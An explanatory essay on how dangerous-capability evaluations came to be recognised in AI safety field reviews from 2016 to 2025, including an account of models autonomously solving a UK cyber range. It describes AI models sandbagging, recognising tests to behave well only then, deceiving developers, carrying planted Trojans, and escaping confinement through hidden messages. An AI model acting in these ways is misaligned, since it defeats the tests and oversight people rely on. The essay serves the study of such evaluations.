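# How dangerous-capability evaluations became a category in reviews of AI safety research

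## What dangerous-capability evaluations and field reviews are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, regardless of whether it is inclined to. Typical examples are helping to build a biological weapon, breaking into a protected computer network, and operating without human control. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits run these tests, and companies use the results to decide what precautions a model needs.

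The work has only recently become a recognised part of AI safety research. Researchers in the field periodically publish surveys, or field reviews, that sort its output into categories. Up to 2021, those reviews had no category for dangerous-capability evaluations. Gavin's 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* had an entry for them, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* made "Evals" (short for evaluations) a top-level category, alongside interpretability and theory. The compilers explain in *Methodology*, a companion page, that they moved it there because the topic had become so large. But categories also depend on where reviewers draw the boundary of their field and how hard they search, so the new heading could reflect a change in the research, in the reviewing, or in both.

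### Capability and propensity

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a paper by 21 authors from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. They define model evaluation as the "empirical assessment of a model's properties". Developers were already testing models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Shevlane and colleagues urged them to test for extreme risks as well, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

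Such testing has to answer two separate questions. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm. A second kind of evaluation tests whether the model has a propensity to use its abilities harmfully when given the choice. Shevlane and colleagues call these alignment evaluations, and they are also known as propensity evaluations. For example, a model could be capable of deception, in that it can compose believable falsehoods and keep track of what to withhold, without having a propensity to mislead people.

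The paper names nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances)
- self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running further copies of itself)

Propensity evaluations instead test for behavior such as seeking power, resisting shutdown, or pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user gave the model. They also test whether the model resists malicious users' attempts to use its dangerous capabilities.

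Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are bad. Capability deserves its own test under this rule because a model without those abilities is safe in this respect even if nobody understands its aims. A model that has them needs strong protection against misuse and strong evidence of good behaviour.

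Capability and propensity also require different evidence. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability. Trying to draw it out, through better instructions, extra tools or further training, is called elicitation. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly raised its performance. Propensity is harder to establish because testers want to know how a model will act in situations they have not staged. If a model says it does not mind being shut down, that is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could also behave well only during the test. It could even hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers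 call sandbagging.

Red-teaming can fall on either side of the distinction. A red team attacks a model, or provokes it to misbehave, to find weaknesses. Its findings may concern an ability, a tendency or a faulty safeguard.

Companies' documents tend to separate capability from propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of one model. Its alignment chapter covers obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, and its preparedness chapter assesses capabilities. The field reviews separate the two less strictly. In the 2025 review, the "capability evals" entry covers tests for any "capability or propensity", and the section containing it also includes tests of deception and a large entry for red-teaming. A top-level section called "Evals" therefore covers much more than dangerous-capability evaluations.

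### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test called Zero Energy on 1 December 2026. AISI is a government body that dates from 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The test concerns the threat of an attacker who uses a model to carry out an entire network intrusion. AISI studies this threat with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for a model to attack. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended network, and two OpenAI models have now beaten a much harder range.

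Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route to the target. A model began on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials, and it had to recover the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse as a credential. The goal is easy to score because a run succeeds only if it produces the right string.

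To elicit the models' capabilities, AISI switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks. This applied the usual distinction between capability and propensity, since a refusal would have revealed nothing about skill. AISI stated the objective but gave no hints, and no person steered the models. AISI thinks human help, a larger budget or better supporting software could have improved the results, so they are a lower bound on the models' ability. In an earlier AISI test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it used up its budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

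GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cybersecurity range in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

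The score is unambiguous, but it measures something narrower than "breaking into a company". A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, so they never had to break through the outer systems. Nobody was there to respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences against credential theft, because that defence worked badly in the simulation. OpenAI had found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This is less of a worry here than in a propensity test, because a model that knows it is being tested can fail on purpose but can't fake a correct hash.

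A score can only inform a decision if there is a threshold to compare it with. Companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of capability to required precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Zero Energy tests the part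 about attacks almost directly, though its network has no human defenders, so it is debatable how well protected it is.

OpenAI had acted before AISI published its findings. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and describes its safeguards as its strongest yet. AISI published its findings two weeks later. They support that classification, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes, but they cannot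 have influenced it unless AISI had shared them privately beforehand.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the agency's advice, which included fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking offline any old system that nobody can patch or monitor. The agency also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

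Governments joined this work late. By the time Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023, ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. That team is now an independent nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

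### Field reviews and their readers

A field review covers a whole field rather than one method or topic. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) is a narrower survey. It reviews only the methods of safety evaluation and classifies them by what they measure, how they measure it and how the results fit into larger decisions. A field review has to place evaluations among the other kinds of safety research.

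Such reviews have been written for different readers. An annual series that ran up to 2021 was for donors, and its author compared each organisation's output with its budget. Gavin wrote in 2023 that directing donations was no longer the main aim. That year's review was a searchable index, made in response to the complaint that nobody had common knowledge of who was working on what. The 2025 review, by the research firm Arb Research, is meant partly to help new researchers orient themselves and see the standing criticisms of each option. Policymakers may be another audience, since Longterm Wiki's summary of the 2024 edition mentions policy discussions alongside researchers and funders.

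From 2023 the reviews are organised by research agenda, a line of work with shared aims or methods that may span many papers and organisations. An entry usually gives the agenda's theory of change, which is the series of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk. For capability evaluations in 2023, the theory was roughly that new models have abilities nobody has noticed, testers keep track of which abilities appear when, and developers learn in time which security measures they need. The titles accurately describe the reviews as "shallow". The 2025 compilers write that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry, so where they place an entry is an informed outsider's judgement.

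A review can recognise a kind of work in four ways, and they mean different things.

- **A tag** is a label on an individual paper, such as "interpretability" or "robustness". It lets a reader find similar papers but makes no claim that the people behind them share a project.
- **An entry** does make that claim. It gives the work a name and a description, usually with a list of researchers and outputs.
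- **A top-level section** makes the work one of the main divisions of the field, with entries of its own underneath.
- **A headcount category** is a heading under which someone counts people, often in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time employees make one. The 2023 review put 13 FTEs at ARC and about 50 elsewhere on capability evaluations.

Papers can be counted in the same way. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists nine papers under its heading for safety evaluations. Counting gives a sense of the category's size, which the other forms do not. A tag may cover hundreds of papers, and a top-level section may reflect how the compilers prefer to organize a review. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) mentions "dangerous capability detection" only as an example topic under red-teaming, though the other review gave evaluations their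 own section that same year.

### Why a category can lag behind the work

Where evaluations belong depends on the meaning of two loosely used terms, "alignment research" and "technical governance". Alignment research in the narrow sense is research into giving models the aims and behaviour their developers intend; in the broad sense, it is all technical work on AI safety. Technical governance is technical work that helps governments or companies set, check and enforce rules for AI.

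These boundaries alone can delay a category. Gavin first wanted to list only alignment research in the narrow sense, until others pointed out that this would leave out most current work, including evaluations. If he had kept to that plan, the 2023 review might have had no entry for evaluations, even though just as many people would have been testing models.

Reviewers also take their categories from earlier reviews. The 2025 compilers began with the previous year's list and adjusted it to the papers they had collected, so a new activity first has to fit under an old heading. It also needs a common name. Before researchers spoke of dangerous-capability evaluations, such a test could be taken for a benchmark, a security exercise or a study of robustness.

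Some of the work is hard to see because reviewers rely mostly on public papers and posts, while a company may test a model internally and publish only a few paragraphs in a release document, or nothing. Gavin included any agenda that the compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on, and guessed that the list was a couple of months out of date. A more thorough search finds more work, which complicates comparisons between years. The 2025 review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. *Methodology* gives two reasons for the increase without trying to separate them: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

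## Reviews from 2016 to 2022, before the category existed

### The Larks reviews

A writer using the pseudonym Larks published the annual reviews for donors from 2016 to 2021. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared the job to what GiveWell does for global health charities.

The 2021 edition, the last in the series, covers the field one organisation at a time. A typical entry describes the organisation, comments on the papers it published between December 2020 and November 2021, and gives its finances. Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget and estimated how urgently it needed money by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the next year. AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop, had about $340,000 and planned to spend about $650,000, so its money would last about half a year. The Machine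 Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on alignment, had enough for about five years.

This was a sensible way to advise donors, but it tended to miss some kinds of work. Larks concentrated on papers, partly because they are easier to measure than outreach, and found it very difficult to judge groups that kept their research private. The method also suited companies poorly. Larks thought an increasing share of the best work was happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where donors could do little. Anthropic's entry lists no research because its first publication came out one day too late for the review.

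Larks's view of how research reduces risk would also have given donors who shared it little reason to look for dangerous-capability evaluations. In that view, researchers find and solve interesting problems, which draws more people into the field, until enough AI researchers care about safety to choose safer techniques voluntarily. Larks added that this route "does not operate via politicians, governments or voters". A dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't solve a problem in this sense, and it is useful mainly if a company or a government acts on the result.

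### The tags of 2021

Larks also tagged papers by topic so that readers could search across organisations. The 2021 edition has 21 tags, none of them for evaluations or testing: agent foundations, amplification, capabilities, community, ethics, fiction, forecasting, game theory, interpretability, IRL (inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour), near-term, obstruction, other, overview, policy, robustness, scenarios, short-term, strategy, translation and value learning.

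Larks described the choice of tags as unscientific and warned that a piece might fit several. "Obstruction", "fiction" and "short-term" each mark only one paper, and Larks tagged a job board "careers", a tag that isn't on the list. If Larks had thought of evaluations as a distinct kind of work, it would have been easy to add a tag for them.

The tag closest in name to "dangerous-capability evaluations" is "capabilities", which Larks gave to three papers. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* is about training agents to handle a wide variety of games and objectives. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced a programming model and tested whether it could write Python functions from descriptions in ordinary language. Larks thought the paper looked more like research that makes AI more capable than like safety research. *RAFT*, a benchmark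 from the nonprofit Ought and others, uses real classification tasks to measure how far models are from automating economically valuable work. The tag therefore covers both building abilities and measuring them. In commenting on these papers, Larks did not discuss whether a model could cause serious harm.

One paper in the edition did address that question. *How Language Models Could Change Disinformation* (2021), by Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, investigated whether GPT-3 could help run a propaganda campaign. The researchers had it write plausible tweets to push a narrative and add partisan slants to articles. Larks tagged the paper "policy", though it would count today as a dangerous-capability evaluation, because Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion and manipulation in their 2023 list of dangerous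 capabilities.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, looks more like a modern evaluation, but it measures what a model tends to say, which is closer to a propensity than to a dangerous capability. It is a fixed set of questions, many of which allude to common misconceptions. A language model learns to continue text as people would, so it may repeat the misconception instead of correcting it. The more advanced models gave false answers more often. Lin and colleagues also used GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true, an early case of one model grading another's answers. Larks tagged the paper "other".

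Other tests in the edition have still other tags:

- *Value Alignment Verification* proposes a set of tests for whether an agent's values match a human's, even when the testers cannot look inside the agent. Larks, who found that last part somewhat implausible, tagged it "value learning".
- *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tests automated filters for toxic language and finds that they produce many false positives. Its tag is "near-term".
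- *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives toy examples of agents that can still find their way around an environment but have learned the wrong objective. Its tag is "robustness".

### Overviews by topic, 2018 to 2021

Larks recommended several overviews that sort research by topic instead. One was *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. It lists the safety problems that researchers had identified for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and surveys attempts to solve them. It also covers public policy and predictions about AGI. A test that measures a danger without removing it doesn't clearly fit in a survey of problems and solutions, though it could be included as part of a proposed solution.

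*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, comes closer. It divides the safety of machine learning (ML) into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which concerns how people and institutions handle AI systems. Monitoring includes discovering abilities that a model's designers did not know it had. GPT-3, for instance, had picked up some arithmetic without explicit training in it. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a model is difficult to deploy safely if nobody knows what it can do. The same argument makes up much of the later case for dangerous-capability evaluations, but the paper treats discovering unknown abilities as one part of monitoring, alongside tasks such as detecting anomalies and hidden backdoors.

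*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (Shah, 2020) arranges research by idea and omits the names of authors and organisations. It links to over 300 of about 500 candidate articles. The headings include value learning, robustness, interpretability, impact regularization (discouraging an AI from having large side effects), forecasting and AI progress, but none is for testing what models can do.

Two passages in the review come close to describing dangerous-capability evaluations. In the first, Shah notes that researchers had begun to use adversarial attacks to evaluate agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Researchers often train and test such an agent in the same environment, so a good score may only mean that it has memorised one course of action. Attacking the agent helps show whether it can cope with other situations.

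The other passage is about corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to keep humans in control, for example by shutting down when asked. Shah discusses a proposal to train an adversary to find situations in which a system behaves incorrigibly, and then train the system not to behave that way. Shah reasons that if the adversary were very likely to find such situations, developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that could be incorrigible. The proposal already contains the idea of a test that a model must pass before deployment, though the test is for a propensity rather than a capability and is mainly meant to improve training.

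Shah mostly reports capabilities as news. The "AI progress" section lists systems that played StarCraft, Dota 2 and poker extremely well, and mentions GPT-2 among several language models that were "eerily good at capturing language". Elsewhere, Shah treats such progress as evidence about how fast AI will improve. Shah also favoured articles with conceptual insight, and left out or only briefly linked papers whose main contribution was a better score on some metric. That preference may also have worked against papers about measurement.

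Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, sorted the field by researchers' reasons for doing their work and found five main approaches:

- addressing a specific account of how AGI could cause a catastrophe
- developing a plan for building safe AGI
- doing work that would help in many possible futures
- clearing up confused concepts
- building the field

Evaluations would fit most easily under work that helps in many futures, where Nanda discusses interpretability, robustness and forecasting. Some of this work overlaps with evaluations, since Nanda hoped interpretability might let researchers detect misalignment before anyone deployed a dangerous system, and forecasting included working out which capabilities to expect and when. But forecasting deals with future models in general, while evaluations test what a particular model can do now.

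Nanda says more about testing in a longer, unfinished draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*. If training gave a model a goal that only resembled the intended one, Nanda thought testers might notice this fairly easily by running the model in a wide range of simulated environments. But a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers would behave well in all of them, so the testers would have to trick it into thinking that training was over. Researchers now call this problem evaluation awareness. It gave anyone who saw deception as the central danger a reason to study what happens inside a model instead of how the model behaves. Nanda drew roughly that conclusion and was especially interested in research on how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

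The objection is weaker against tests of capability, because a model cannot fake a pass. In 2021, though, these overviews mainly discussed tests of whether a system would behave as intended, and discussed tests of how much harm it could do much less.

### The 2022 overview and ARC's project

Work on dangerous-capability evaluations appears in a 2022 review by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which summarises 24 organisations, researchers and projects. The revised version credits the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with two lines of work. The better known was Eliciting Latent Knowledge, an attempt to make a model report what it really believes about the world. The other was an evaluation of power-seeking in large language models, run by Beth Barnes. This project grew into ARC Evals.

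Barnes was simulating situations in which a language model tries to gain power, and turning them into a dataset for testing other models. The aim was to estimate how close a model was to being dangerous, so that a company could know whether it was safe to build a larger one. Barnes hoped to automate the process, so that a program could make this estimate about as well as an ideal human evaluator. Larsen and Lifland specify that the tests were about whether a model could seek power successfully, not whether it was aligned. Shevlane and colleagues drew the same distinction in a paper a year later.

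The two writers valued the project for different reasons. Lifland was very excited about it because people had speculated a lot about whether models understood their own situation but had hardly studied it empirically. Lifland cared more about careful human evaluation than about the automated score, and thought that vivid examples of a model seeking power could convince other ML researchers to take the risk seriously.

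Larsen was more doubtful. Measuring models as they improve only helps if they improve gradually enough for someone to notice the danger and respond, and Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that abilities would jump too fast for that. If progress was slower, the hard part would be getting companies to slow down when the results were bad. Larsen thought this would be hugely valuable if it worked, and that even if it didn't, the results might show alignment researchers how language models were likely to fail.

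Larsen and Lifland describe several other tests in separate entries. Sam Bowman's laboratory at New York University was making datasets for evaluating language models and helping to run a prize for tasks on which larger models do worse. The Truthful AI project was developing standards and datasets for truthfulness. The company Encultured was building a video game that an aligned AI should be able to play without ruining it for everyone else. The Center for AI Safety ran a competition to detect Trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. A few hundred examples among three million in the training data can make a model misbehave on certain rare inputs while it acts normally on all others.

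The overview doesn't group these projects together. Its appendix sorts organisations by how conceptual or applied their work is, and puts ARC among the "mostly conceptual" ones. That label was reasonable for ARC as a whole, but it leaves out ARC's work testing models.

### Why there was no category

The documents suggest that these reviews had no category for dangerous-capability evaluations partly because some of the work was not being done, and partly because some was being done under other names. Another possible explanation, that reviews that go organisation by organisation could not show the work, adds little.

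Dangerous-capability evaluation seems to have been almost absent as a research agenda in 2021. Larks's entry for ARC that year covers scaling up human oversight of AI and eliciting honest answers from models, but not testing for dangerous abilities. No other organisation in the edition has such testing as its programme. Even in 2022, Barnes's project was one part of an organisation with three researchers, and no other entry in that overview has the stated aim of measuring how close models are to being dangerous.

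But some of the work, people and arguments behind the later category were already there. CSET had run its disinformation experiments. OpenAI had delayed the release of an earlier GPT model to give people time to adapt to the risks it perceived, which required some judgement of what the model could do. Larks's 2020 edition includes a paper by Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane, first author of the 2023 paper, on whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Larks tagged it "strategy". The 2021 edition includes a paper in which Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark recommend that governments build up the capacity to monitor AI development, two years before the UK founded AISI. Larks tagged that one "policy".

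Different names therefore explain part of the gap, though how much depends on how broadly evaluations are defined. Seven of the 2021 papers described above could arguably go under the broad "Evals" heading of the 2025 review: the studies of disinformation, truthfulness, code, text classification, value alignment, toxicity and wrongly learned objectives. Larks spread them over six tags. Only the disinformation study clearly qualifies as a dangerous-capability evaluation, and one paper would hardly have justified a category.

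Sorting by organisation made the tests harder to see as a group, but it doesn't fully explain why they had no category. Each of the seven papers is in a different part of Larks's review: the entries for the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET, OpenAI, Ought, DeepMind and AI Safety Camp, and a section for other research. But Larks's tags, which cut across organisations, didn't group the papers either. Shah and Nanda organised their overviews by topic and still had no heading for evaluations. Larsen and Lifland mostly went organisation by organisation, yet had no trouble describing Barnes's project once it existed.

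None of these reviews, however organised, could have recorded unpublished tests. Their omissions are therefore good evidence about the published research but weak evidence about what companies did internally.

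## The yearly lists of research agendas, 2023 to 2025

Gavin Leech and co-authors gave evaluations a heading in their 2023 review. They updated the list twice, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. They started each new edition from the previous year's list, so the three reviews are easier to compare with each other than with earlier reviews. The table tracks the entry for capability evaluations, which is each edition's closest category to dangerous-capability evaluations.

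| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of evals in the taxonomy | Part of "Understand existing models" | Part of "Understand existing models" | Top-level section with 12 entries |
| Staff on capability evals (FTEs) | 13 at ARC, about 50 elsewhere | 100 or more | 100 or more |
| Theory of change | Developers learn which security measures they already need | Developers and regulators learn this, and regulation depends on it | Same as 2024 |
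| Groups named | ARC Evals, DeepMind, Apollo, Palisade | METR, AISI, Apollo, Epoch | METR, AISI, Apollo |
| Links in the whole review | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |

Between 2024 and 2025, only the first and last rows changed much. The compilers moved evaluations up a level but did not raise their estimate of how many people work on capability evaluations or change their account of what the work is for. The estimate of "100 or more" has no upper limit, so staff numbers could have grown somewhat without changing it.

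### 2023: safety but not alignment

The 2023 review had four sections: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. "Evals" was the first part of the first section, and Leech explained it as figuring out how a trained model behaves. The same section included interpretability, which is about what a model computes internally. Evals already had five entries in 2023: capability evaluations, red-teaming, a search for odd behaviour in models, a project on how language models interact with each other, and work that supports regulation.

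Leech widened the review beyond alignment research partly because of evaluations. He described them, along with the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, as "safety but not alignment".

The entry for capability evaluations covered tools for checking whether a model had a certain capability or kind of misalignment, so it mixed capability and propensity from the start. Leech acknowledged that the tools were crude, since testers usually took a few samples from a vast range of possible behaviour and hoped to do better later. The theory of change involved only companies, which would hopefully extrapolate from the results "and eventually panic".

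The review estimated that capability evaluations had about $20 million in funding, not counting new government efforts. About 63 people worked on them, compared with about 80 on the most ambitious kind of interpretability and very roughly 1,000 on what the review called prosaic alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs through further training. The review gave a question mark instead of a staff estimate for red-teaming, and no theory of change.

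The fifth entry is called "The other evals (groundwork for regulation)". Leech wrote that much of what evaluation organisations and governance teams do is meant to motivate and support sensible regulation, not to study models. They develop procedures, shocking case studies, and measures that politicians can understand. He thought this might be the most valuable work of all in the very short term, but didn't belong in a technical list. The entry has no names, staff estimate or papers. He included it to distinguish such work from understanding how dangerous capabilities emerge.

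That distinction is about purpose and is hard to apply to particular tests, so the entry is more useful as a warning about mixed motives than as a way to sort papers. A test of a model's ability to copy itself to another computer uses the same tasks and produces the same score whether the tester wants to understand the model or persuade a minister. Beth Barnes's project at ARC had both uses in 2022, when Eli Lifland valued it partly for the vivid examples it might produce.

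Government testing was even less prominent. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion page for lists that Leech cut from the main review, mentions in one line that the UK government now has "an evals/alignment lab of sorts" and in another that the US government will soon have one. Both lines are under "Meta, mysteries, more", alongside a video game project and some decision theory. This is understandable, since the British institute was new and the American one did not yet exist, but the 2023 estimates of staff and money therefore leave out institutions that are central in the later editions.

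Control evaluations, which the nonprofit Redwood Research was developing, were also outside the evals heading because they test the precautions around a model rather than the model itself. Testers secretly replace a model with one they have deliberately misaligned, then run a simulated deployment to see whether the people in charge identify the bad model before it causes a catastrophe. Leech put this work under "Control the thing" and guessed that ten people worked on it.

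### 2024: a barometer for risk

The 2024 edition kept evals in the same place but cut the entries from five to three. The compilers moved the project on interacting language models to the "Graveyard", their list of inactive work, and removed the separate entry for policy-related evals.

Support for regulation, which in 2023 had been a reason to put some evaluations in a separate entry, became part of the case for the main entry in 2024. The theory of change for capability evaluations now included regulators, as well as companies, learning from the results, and it ended with a new sentence, "You can't regulate without them." The compilers also wanted the 2024 edition to help policy people find someone to talk to, which had not been an aim of the first edition.

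At the same time, the compilers became more doubtful that evaluations belonged in the review. Under the "Evals" heading they wrote, "Arguably not itself safety work but a useful input." In 2023 they had doubted only whether evaluations were alignment research.

A new line in each entry made the same doubt more specific. The compilers guessed which "orthodox" alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. The list includes the problems that human values are fragile and hard to specify, that a model's goals may generalise badly to unfamiliar situations, and that a superintelligence could fool the people supervising it. For capability and safety evaluations, the compilers wrote "none; a barometer for risk".

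This is a strong claim because it concerns evaluations that succeed. Even a perfect test of whether a model could build a weapon would not make human values any easier to specify. But Dalrymple's list is about making a superintelligence safe, and a test can be valuable without helping with that. A test that shows a company should delay a release may prevent harm from a model that is far from superintelligent.

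The compilers weren't entirely consistent about this. They credited red-teaming with helping on two of the problems, that goals may generalise badly and that an AI confined to a secure system may escape by hiding messages or tricking people. But red teams also find faults and usually leave others to fix them. The difference may be that the red-teaming entry includes studies such as *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers deliberately make a model misaligned to test whether safety methods work on it. Such studies are closer to research on solutions.

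The entries for the British and American government institutes, which had moved from the appendix into the main list, show a similar difference. The UK institute's entry describes its work as technical research to enable sensible governance, with a theory of change that includes improving evals, measuring harms, developing safety cases and building an international consensus. One listed output is the two institutes' joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The compilers thought that both institutes could help with a problem called "Fair, sane pivotal processes", roughly whether people make the decisive choices about powerful AI in a fair and sensible way. So they considered pre-release testing to help with none of the problems as a research agenda, but with one or two as part of the work of a government body, where there is an institution to act on the result.

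The staff estimates in these entries overlap. The review estimates that each government institute has 10 to 50 people. It also lists AISI among the groups in the capability entry, which it estimates at 100 or more people, so adding the three figures would count some people twice.

In their 2024 editorial, the compilers argued that any alignment test with public questions will probably end up in models' training data and soon stop meaning anything. They also compared evaluations with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. If nobody can make a convincing safety case, they argued, there is a clear rule for getting people to stop, but evaluations have no such rule. Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's are meant to supply the rule that an evaluation lacks by itself, so the contrast applies mainly to tests that no framework refers to.

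The capability entry lists several kinds of work. Some are clearly tests for dangerous capabilities, such as *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* and WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. FrontierMath and SWE-bench test mathematics and programming, and have no special connection with harm. Four works demonstrate models that deceive people or only pretend to be aligned, and several others discuss how to do evaluations properly.

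### 2025: a section of its own

The earlier editions separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them. In 2025 the compilers instead separated black-box work, which studies and changes a model's behaviour from outside, from white-box work, which looks inside the model. This removed the category "Understand existing models", so evaluations needed a new place whether or not they had grown.

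The black-box section was the obvious place for evals, since most evaluations look only at what a model does. The compilers explained that "'Evals' is so massive it gets a top-level section." Arb Research's counts of the works under each entry add up to 222 for black-box safety and 183 for evals. A combined section would have made up more than half of the review, not counting its separate lists for individual companies.

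Some top-level sections are small, however. "Safety by construction" has 13 works and "Make AI solve it" has 25. Leech added "Multi-agent first", which has 62, to reflect a trend among people new to the field, as he explains in *AI in 2025* (2025). A top-level section therefore shows that the compilers thought a kind of work was distinct and worth finding quickly, but not necessarily that there was much of it.

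The 2025 edition drops the remark that evals are arguably not safety work. It defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, and lists five kinds: restraining capabilities, instruction-following, value alignment, control and "risk awareness". The 2024 definition was similar but had no such list. Evaluations fit easily under risk awareness, so the compilers no longer had to treat them as an outside input to safety work.

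The section has 12 entries. The staff estimates are the compilers' own, in full-time equivalents.

| Entry | What it tests or does | Works listed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evals | Whether a model has a given capability or propensity | 34 | 100+ |
| Autonomy evals | Long, complex tasks done without help | 13 | 10–50 |
| WMD evals | Knowledge and skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons | 6 | 10–50 |
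| Self-replication evals | Getting hold of computers and making copies of itself | 3 | 10–20 |
| Situational awareness evals | Understanding itself and recognising a test | 11 | 30–70 |
| Steganography evals | Hiding information in its output | 5 | 1–10 |
| AI deception evals | Deceptive behaviour such as manipulation | 13 | 30–80 |
| AI scheming evals | Secretly pursuing a long-term goal while seeming to comply | 7 | 30–60 |
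| Sandbagging evals | Underperforming on purpose | 9 | 10–50 |
| AGI metrics | Progress towards fully human-level AI | 5 | 10–50 |
| Various red-teams | Attacks on current models | 57 | 100+ |
| Other evals | Honesty, resistance to shutdown, flattery of users | 20 | 20–50 |

The staff figures can't be added up, because the same people appear under several entries. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, for example, is named under the entries for capability, situational awareness and scheming. The 2025 entry "Other evals" covers tests that did not fit anywhere else, and is unrelated to the 2023 entry with almost the same name, which covered policy work.

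Part of the section exists because of problems with the rest of it. The compilers' list of criticisms of capability evals includes one study finding that models often recognize when they are being evaluated and another finding that models can underperform strategically. Each problem now has its own entry. The theory of change for the sandbagging entry is that researchers can find out whether a model is deceiving their safety tests before anyone deploys it. The situational awareness entry has a similar aim, and the two entries list 20 works in total. These works measure properties of models, largely to find out how far to trust other evaluations.

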